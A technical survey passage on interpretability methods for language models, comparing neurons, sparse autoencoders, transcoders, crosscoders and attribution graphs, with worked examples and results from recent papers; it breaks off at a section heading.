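The 95% is the least informative of these results. Random text rarely contains anything close to a neuron's subject, so even a loose description such as "American states" might do well for the Colorado neuron. The second test is harder because an estimate has to be right about strength as well as subject, and the score depends on how the estimate affects the model's behavior. If removing a neuron caused ten units of damage, of which eight were repairable, a score of 73% would mean that the estimates repaired almost six. But the test covered only strong activations, so it doesn't show how well the descriptions fit weak ones.

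### An audit of neuron poles

Cammarata studied a different model, Qwen3-32B, and counted each pole of a neuron separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

These percentages depend on several choices, as Cammarata acknowledges. The most important is how far down the activation range to look. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to people connected with him and to MAGA hats. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each neuron has one job if only strong activations count, but may have several if weak ones are included. La Rosa and colleagues' count for an image network was sensitive to the same choice.

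How many jobs a neuron has also depends on what counts as a single job. Responding to the same idiom in two languages could be one job or two. Cammarata's own tools sometimes showed jobs that seemed unrelated because the tools used only the text before a token. For instance, some of the *Titanic* neuron's odd activations turned out to occur where the next word was "boat".

Cammarata thinks why things share a neuron matters more than the exact score, because an arbitrary mixture would be a serious obstacle, while a mixture with a history might be understandable. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake its inputs for an arbitrary mixture. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures, but these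 samples were small.

Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Counting poles is fair if the sign is always recorded, since the model can process the two signs differently, but it makes the 90% hard to compare with OpenAI's 1.7%. The two figures also come from different models, tools and criteria. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

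### What neurons add to the residual stream

Cammarata is also a co-author of the paper by Tigges and colleagues, so their findings are not fully independent. Shone and Dunlap, who did their work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They tested each of three objections to treating neurons as basic units by examining what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them.

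One objection is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap reply that this needn't matter if the neuron has the same effect each time. They used the J-lens to read which words each neuron's output vector promotes, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The main example is a neuron that promotes "John" in two unrelated facts. Earlier studies relied on automated descriptions of what activates a neuron, but a description of this kind for the "John" neuron doesn't mention "John".

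This finding covers only concepts that a neuron promotes at the same time. A neuron may still promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The result also depends on the J-lens, which would show only "John" if a neuron added "John" together with something that has no single-token name. In Anthropic's October 2026 research update, Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some text positions add noise to the average that the J-lens relies on. Their revised version mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor readouts, and it might find second concepts that the original missed.

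Another objection is that the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer. If so, a vector that means "John" in layer 28 might mean something else in layer 15, and researchers would have to interpret vectors separately for each layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving the outputs of neurons to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, though not necessarily all. This fits the design of the residual stream.

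The last objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap largely accept this. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that can each be interpreted individually. However, nobody can find or edit a fact by looking for a single neuron that holds it.

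The same pattern appears in grammar. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing one of the six barely affects the prediction, but removing all of them badly disrupts it. Groups like this one, with up to 128 neurons each, accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts. Small sets of neurons clearly produce some of the model's behavior, but this method leaves most prompts unexplained.

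### Text that the sample leaves out

All these findings depend on the text that researchers ran through the models. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters argues that this is a serious limitation in the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). Elhage and colleagues justified the field in 2021 partly by the hope of explaining harmful behaviour and anticipating it in future models. Such behaviour tends to appear in unusual situations, so an account of neurons that works only on familiar text would fail in the cases where it is most needed.

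The post asks which documents Goodfire used and suggests several harder kinds of text:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words and phrases strung together
- "glitch tokens", such as "solidgoldmagikarp", which make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other documents that developers emphasize in training
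- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also proposes testing whether people learn more from an explanation of the model's behaviour than from just reading the prompt.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. If a trigger occurs on average once in every N tokens, a random sample of N tokens has a probability of about 1/e, or 37%, of not containing it. Even a corpus of 10 billion tokens could therefore miss a trigger that occurs once in 10 billion. Average loss can also hide rare failures. Suppose that removing weak activations ruins the model's predictions on one token in a million, raising the loss there by 10. The average loss would rise by only 0.00001, compared with 0.058 in the example above. The model could therefore lose a rare behaviour completely within a 2.9% rise in average loss, and that behaviour might be the dangerous one.

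The most direct reply from defenders of neurons is that learned features have the same problem in a worse form. A dictionary trained without a certain kind of text may have no feature for it, whereas the neurons are already part of the network, and a researcher who obtains new text can examine them without retraining anything. This is a good argument for neurons over dictionaries, but it doesn't make existing descriptions of neurons any more complete.

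A neuron also can only add or subtract the same vector, however unusual the text that activates it. A researcher who knows what that vector does therefore knows something about the neuron's effect on untested text. Several neurons could still combine in an unexpected way, and later layers could respond differently in an unfamiliar context.

Researchers can also look beyond the sample. In Tigges and colleagues' third test, the judge wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than any passage in the corpus. But it worked from descriptions based on the neurons' known behaviour, so this method is better suited to finding stronger examples of a known mode than to finding an unknown one. To find hidden behaviour that comes from later training, Shone and Dunlap's work on safety applications compares the retrained model's neurons with the original's.

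Researchers can sometimes work out what activates a neuron from the model's weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) demonstrates this for GPT-2 Small. Some of that model's attention heads gather information about the surrounding text in a stable way, and a short "calibration text" is enough to approximate their combined effect on first-layer neurons. The method uncovered a neuron that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English, and it can find neurons that were never active on the calibration text. This is the closest thing to a direct answer to the objection, but so far the method applies only to the first layer of a small model from 2019.

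## The case for learned directions within a layer

A layer of a language model has a few thousand neurons, while the text it processes involves far more than a few thousand concepts. Researchers who favour learned directions hold that the network represents concepts as directions, that a layer contains more of these than it has neurons, and that a dictionary fitted to the activations can recover them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write an activation vector x as

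x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

Each d_i is a direction of length 1, f_i is the strength of feature i on this input, and b is a constant vector. The number of features, m, exceeds the number of neurons, but only a few strengths are above zero at a time. In this view, some features can be single neurons, but not most of them.

Activations often combine by addition, which is one reason to expect a layer to represent features as directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together. The sum of the first two activation vectors resembled the third. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, although adding the raw pixels did not work.

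Superposition lets a layer hold more features than neurons, as long as few features are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that finding these features is then a known mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning. Without sparsity, nobody could work out the strengths of 4,000 features from the activations of 500 neurons, because countless combinations would fit equally well.

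### Three ways to find directions

Suppose a researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs and puts them in a table A, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all approximate this table as the product of two others:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

The columns of D are the directions, and each row of Z contains their strengths, or codes, for one input. Many pairs of D and Z would fit, so the result depends on the constraints. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) compares these constraints.

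| Method | Constraint | Assumption about features |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | directions at right angles, in order of variance | no more features than neurons, and no overlap |
| NMF | no negative numbers in Z or D | features add up but never cancel |
| SAE | a small network computes the codes, and few are nonzero | few features are active at once |

PCA picks the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It cannot return more directions than there are neurons. Because it orders directions by variance, it also tends to rank rare features low. A feature that adds 1 along its direction on one token in 10,000 contributes a variance of about 0.0001, while a meaningless fluctuation of ±0.1 on every token contributes 0.01, a hundred times as much.

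NMF suits activations that have passed through ReLU, because they are never negative, but the residual stream and gated neurons have negative values. The usual workaround, as in *SCoCCA* (2026), is to add a constant to every activation so that the lowest becomes zero, but an inactive neuron then has a positive value. PCA needs only a multiplication to find the codes for a new input, whereas NMF requires solving an equation each time, as *ConSim* (2025) notes. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) suggests that this nonlinear step may be essential for finding good concepts.

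A 2012 experiment on word vectors by Murphy and colleagues, which Klindt and colleagues recount, supports the use of sparse, non-negative codes. People tried to spot the odd word out in lists taken from each direction. Their precision was 46% with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and 92% with non-negative sparse codes. The two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the constraints made the directions much easier to read without making them noticeably more informative.

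### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from them. In the version Bricken and colleagues used, these are

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b

where the columns of W_d are the dictionary elements. Training adjusts the weights and the biases, b and b_e, to minimize the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

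The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second, an L1 penalty, shrinks the codes and pushes many of them to zero. A larger λ gives sparser codes and a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions.

For a worked example, take two gated neurons and a dictionary of three elements:

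d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), d_3 = (−0.6, −0.8)

For simplicity, let the biases be zero and the encoder weights equal the directions. The activation vector x = (−2, 4) then gives the following codes.

| Element | Weighted sum | Code after ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| d_1 | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| d_2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | (−2.64, 3.52) |
| d_3 | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (−2.64, 3.52), and the error is (0.64, 0.48), with a squared length of 0.64. The squared length of x is 20, so one element out of three accounts for 96.8% of it. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.64 + 0.1 × 4.4 = 1.08.

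The method becomes less reliable when features are active together. If features 1 and 2 have strengths 3 and 5, the activations are 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0, 4). The encoder produces the codes (0, 3.2, 0), so it misses feature 1 and underestimates feature 2. Overlaps are usually much smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, and real encoders have their own weights, which training can tilt away from similar features to reduce this error.

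The L1 penalty also distorts the codes. In the first example, lowering the code from 4.4 to 4.35 makes the reconstruction slightly worse but reduces the loss from 1.08 to 1.0775. Two later designs limit the number of active codes instead of their size:

- TopK keeps the K largest codes and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it on GPT-4.
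- JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each element its own threshold θ_i. A code passes unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and becomes zero otherwise. The penalty depends on how many codes are nonzero.

Suppose four elements have weighted sums of 4.4, 1.0, 0.3 and −2. The three designs treat them as follows.

| Design | Codes |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.4, 1.0, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 4.4, 1.0, 0, 0 |
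| JumpReLU with thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.5 | 4.4, 0, 0.3, 0 |

TopK uses the same number of active elements for a simple input as for a complicated one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) fixed only the average number across a batch of inputs. Their version reconstructed activations better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU, which makes the number of active elements harder to control. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one JumpReLU autoencoder trained with added noise ended up with 122 active elements instead of the intended 256. These differences affect the quality of a dictionary, but all the designs describe activations as a sum of directions.

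### The results that convinced the field

Bricken and colleagues first considered training a network whose neurons would be readable from the start. They forced models to use very few neurons at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. To see why, suppose that four equally common situations are each followed by a different token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron detects only one situation, the model splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects two of the situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the less readable neuron, even without superposition.

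The team instead learned dictionaries of features by training autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 elements, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. The team preferred autoencoders to more powerful algorithms partly because those might find features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

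One of the researchers then rated neurons and features without knowing which were which. The rubric had five parts:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- consistency with the tokens that activated the unit strongly (0–5)
- consistency with the tokens the unit promoted (0–3)
- a clear gap in strength between promoted tokens that fitted and those that didn't (0–1)
- specificity of the interpretation (0–3)

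The median feature scored 12 out of a possible 14, while the median neuron scored 0. The maximum was 14 rather than 15 because the fourth part of the score didn't apply if all the promoted tokens fitted. The examples came from the whole activation range, not just the top. In an automated test, Claude used descriptions of the features and neurons to judge which tokens they promoted. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

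One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens. It made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature. In a replication on another one-layer model, Neel Nanda found that a single neuron accounted well for only 4% of the features. Another 4% needed two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% involved many more.

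To check whether the features merely reflected patterns in the text, the team also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another dictionary on its activations. They could make little sense of the resulting features, apart from those for single tokens. The original features had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest matches in a second transformer trained from a different random start, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

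This was strong evidence that a dictionary could find meaningful directions that no single neuron revealed. It was weaker evidence about large models, because the features in a one-layer model affect the output almost directly. The dictionary was also incomplete, since replacing the neurons' activations with its reconstruction preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provided. The ratings excluded 460 features that were never or almost never active.

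In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million elements, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

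The most famous feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When they set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on division by zero, on invalid inputs and on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising the feature's activation made the model predict an error message for correct code. Setting it to a strongly negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Such interventions are better evidence than a list of examples because the team had based its interpretations on the inputs alone.

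*Scaling Monosemanticity* also compared features with neurons. For 82% of a sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the feature descriptions predicted new activations significantly better. However, each neuron had to fit a single description, whereas Tigges and colleagues later allowed several modes, so the 2024 comparison does not settle how readable neurons are.

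Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The team estimated that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion active elements. Several broader features can together identify a concept that has no feature of its own, so the reconstruction may still preserve it, but the concept is harder to find.

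### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use sparse autoencoders routinely. *Llama Scope* (2024) provided ready-made dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, and *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used TopK autoencoders to trace how a model's representations develop during training. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that features are better than neurons for studying what a model knows. Standard autoencoders treat each token separately, although a topic can last for pages and a punctuation mark for one token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore introduces a dictionary that learns a separate timescale for each feature. The dictionary uses BatchTopK during training and a fixed threshold afterwards, so that a token's codes then do not depend on the rest of the batch.

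Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the automated description test to autoencoders trained on small image patches, using a captioning model to turn the patches into text. The test scores did not correlate with standard measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity, and those measures did not correlate with one another. Templeton and colleagues had found that dictionaries with a low training loss tended to have interpretable features. The vision results suggest that researchers cannot rely on that relationship and should test interpretability directly.

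In the standard case that *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) analyses, the method assumes that the features fully determine the activations through a linear relation, that few features are active at once, and that no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activations. The right dictionary is recoverable in principle if these conditions hold. Training still produces a dictionary when they fail, and a low reconstruction error is then not proof that its elements are the network's own features.

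### Circles and curves

Some concepts may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent the days of the week, and also the months, in a circle in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of about 0.62, so they can't be distinguished by that coordinate alone. A dictionary could have a separate element for each day, but a list of seven elements would not show that Tuesday comes after Monday.

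*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, makes a more detailed case by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to keep a running count of characters and compare it with the width of earlier lines.

The team averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. When the team replaced the activations in those six dimensions with the average for another count, the model broke the line in a different place, so the curve is part of the mechanism. A curve like this, where position represents a quantity, is called a feature manifold.

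The dictionary had represented the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts. At one word in an example, two features were active, one for counts of about 35–55 and the other for 45–65. Their relative strengths gave a position between them, and the ten features together reproduced the curve closely, apart from slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat features and curves as two descriptions of the same thing.

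The curve makes the computation easier to explain. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is near. Describing this with features takes a large set of connections between two families, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". But they found the curve through the features. They had first tried without them and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. Fitting a curve also requires knowing which quantity to plot, which is easy for a character count and much harder for an abstract concept.

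Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, challenge the weekday example. If the circle represents a continuous quantity, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, moved the model's activations around it at an early layer, and measured the effect on a late one. The late layer changed little near each day but abruptly between days. These regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like seven spokes.

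They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", changing the hour moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" moved them about as much as changing the hour did. Pushing a weekday's activation halfway towards its neighbour's had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, but pushing it off the ring in a different direction shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

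A dictionary can represent seven separate states well, so this result weakens the best-known argument for circular features. The result does not apply to character counts, where every point along the curve is a real count or lies between two adjacent ones. Days are also separate words, which may make a model unusually likely to treat them as separate states. Gupta and colleagues found that excluding the names of the days from the model's predictions weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it.

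### Features that do not form a dictionary

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq raises a different objection, which applies even if every feature is a single direction. In his example, a model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, and others read the "size" direction whether the subject is an elephant, a house or an economy, so both kinds of direction are features that the model uses.

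A dictionary cannot give both an animal and its attributes their correct strengths. Suppose that, counting only two attributes, "elephant" is 0.8 of size and −0.6 of furriness. When an elephant is present, the circuit for elephants reads 1 and the circuit for size reads 0.8. But an elephant code of 1 already reproduces the activations, so adding a code for size would make the reconstruction overshoot. If the dictionary uses animals, the circuit for size appears to have small connections to a thousand animals, and if it uses attributes, the circuit for elephants has fifty connections. Splitting the strengths between the two makes both circuits look complicated.

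One reply is that the attributes are the real units in this model and an elephant is just a common combination of them, since the model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq answers that some circuits still read the elephant direction specifically, and that an explanation in terms of attributes would hide this. He also suggests giving the animals fifty more dimensions of their own. This would distinguish the elephant from the rabbit, but he expects the difficulty would remain.

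The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often real models have this structure. Dictionaries could still help discover features, since an element for "elephant" would point in a direction that the model uses. But the example gives a reason not to infer from a good reconstruction that a dictionary correctly lists the variables in the model's computation. Bushnaq instead proposes breaking the weights into simple circuits first, then identifying the features from the directions that those circuits read and write.

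## The case for features that span several layers

A dictionary for one layer describes only that layer, but the residual stream carries information forward to all later layers. If a model detects in layer 5 that a text is about Copenhagen and still uses this in layer 25, separate dictionaries for these layers may contain about twenty "Copenhagen" features. Researchers who favour cross-layer features want to count them as one, because the repeats make an explanation longer but no more informative.

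*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two features that persist through five layers and combine into a third, which is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries for each layer would need 13 features to describe this (5 + 5 + 3), while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would need three.

A model may also need to strengthen the same feature repeatedly. In many models the residual stream grows longer from layer to layer, and normalization rescales it before each block reads it, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the input to later blocks. A vector of length 5 is half as long as a stream of length 10 but a twentieth as long as one of length 100. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Circuit Tracing* that the model must therefore keep amplifying information it still needs.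 Neighbouring layers may also each supply part of one feature, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

Sparse autoencoders describe what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computes them. To find out how a feature before an MLP block affects one after it, researchers have to go through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer holds for only one input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by imitating the whole block. Their transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the block's input, x, and its prediction, ŷ, is compared with the block's output:

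loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

The advantage is that connections between features become simple. If feature i has output vector d_i and a later feature j has input vector e_j, the direct contribution of i to j is

f_i × (d_i · e_j)

Feature i's activation depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed after training. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to feature j's weighted sum whenever feature i's activation is 3. Dunefsky and colleagues inferred what some features respond to without looking at any text. They compared one feature's input vector with the model's token vectors and found that "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky" would activate it most, which suggested that it responds to Polish and other European surnames.

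In a blind test on a 410-million-parameter model, 41 of 50 transcoder features were judged interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. The difference is too small to favour transcoders, but the result suggests that their simpler connections do not make features harder to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of these features closely match single neurons.

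A transcoder of this kind still covers only one layer. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, reads the activations of several layers, combines them into one set of codes and rebuilds every layer from those codes:

f = ReLU(W_e¹x¹ + W_e²x² + … + W_eᴸxᴸ + b_e)

x̂^ℓ = W_d^ℓ f + b_d^ℓ

Training penalizes the reconstruction error in every layer, plus each feature's strength multiplied by the total length of its output vectors. A feature can point in a different direction in each layer, but it counts as one feature because a single code controls it in all of them. This flexibility mattered because most features' directions drifted substantially across layers, though less than chance would produce. In contrast, Shone and Dunlap found that the outputs of neurons keep roughly the same meaning across most layers.

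On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a substantially lower loss than 18 sparse autoencoders with the same total number of features. This is good evidence that the layers contain a lot of repeated structure, although the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. But features in a dictionary shared across layers do not necessarily span those layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that only one or two layers effectively drive the average crosscoder feature, even though its output weights are spread evenly over all the layers. *fmxcoders* restricts the weights to a simpler form and hides random layers during training, which reduced the reconstruction error by 25–50% and roughly doubled a measure of how consistently features behave across layers.

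### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, combined the two ideas. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_e^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the predicted MLP output is

ŷ^ℓ = W_d^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_d^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_d^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

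The prediction for layer 3, for example, is the sum of contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty,

λ × sum of tanh(c · ‖W_d,i‖ · a_i) over all features i

where ‖W_d,i‖ is the length of all of feature i's output vectors joined end to end. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features.

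The method needs many parameters because every feature has a separate output vector for each layer it writes to. A model with 17 MLP layers needs 153 sets of output weights instead of 17. The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest version for the research model had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest version for Haiku had an average of 235 active features and an error of about 21.7%.

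### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

The team then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's features for the MLP neurons and keeping the attention blocks. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the replacement still differs considerably from the original. This is partly because an error in one layer alters the input to the next. If each of 17 layers had a 4% chance of ruining the prediction, only about half of the predictions would remain correct (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5).

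Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement, measured on prompts from the task under study rather than varied text.

To explain the model's answer to one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it fits that prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the factors by which normalization rescales the residual stream. They keep both fixed.
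2. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. Each difference is an error node.

This local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The method guarantees this however good or bad the features are, so the matching output is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation threshold. The influence of an active feature s on a later feature t is therefore the product a_s × w_(s→t), where a_s is the activation of s and the weight w_(s→t) adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the attention blocks. These influences are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. If a feature receives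 3 from one feature, 1.5 from another and −0.5 from an error node, its weighted sum is 4. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the −0.5 cannot be traced further back.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges so that those entering any node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

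B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

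The graph contained both mechanisms. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. These two branches met at features that promote "Austin". A shortcut also led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

To test the graph, the team inhibited groups of features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but not the "Texas" features. Directly inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

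In the most informative test, the team swapped the features for one state with those for another. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required stronger activations.

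This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, but weaker evidence that the graph is complete, because the interventions pushed features well beyond their normal range and changed whole groups at once. Some of the effects on other features were also guaranteed in advance, since the method holds the earlier layers' MLP outputs at preset values. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's answer. The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Arora and colleagues later used neurons to trace how a model answers the same kind of question.

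### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with separate transcoders for each layer on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features in both cases.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path from the prompt to the output | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Graph completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

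The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node. The graph completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from non-error nodes. Cross-layer features therefore help most with tracing complete paths. Both kinds of transcoder also did better than neurons whose weaker activations were set to zero.

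Interventions give a more direct comparison with the original model. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the team disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

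The method can fail on unusual text. In one test, a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, produced almost nothing but error nodes on the scrambled words, so the team could not trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. This is an example of the problem that testingthewaters raised.

Other groups have broadly confirmed that cross-layer transcoders outperform per-layer ones. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint report with researchers from five organizations, found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The benefit is less clear in image models, where *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports similar performance for the two kinds. Both performed worse when they replaced the MLPs in every layer and at every position.

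### Steps that a cross-layer feature can skip

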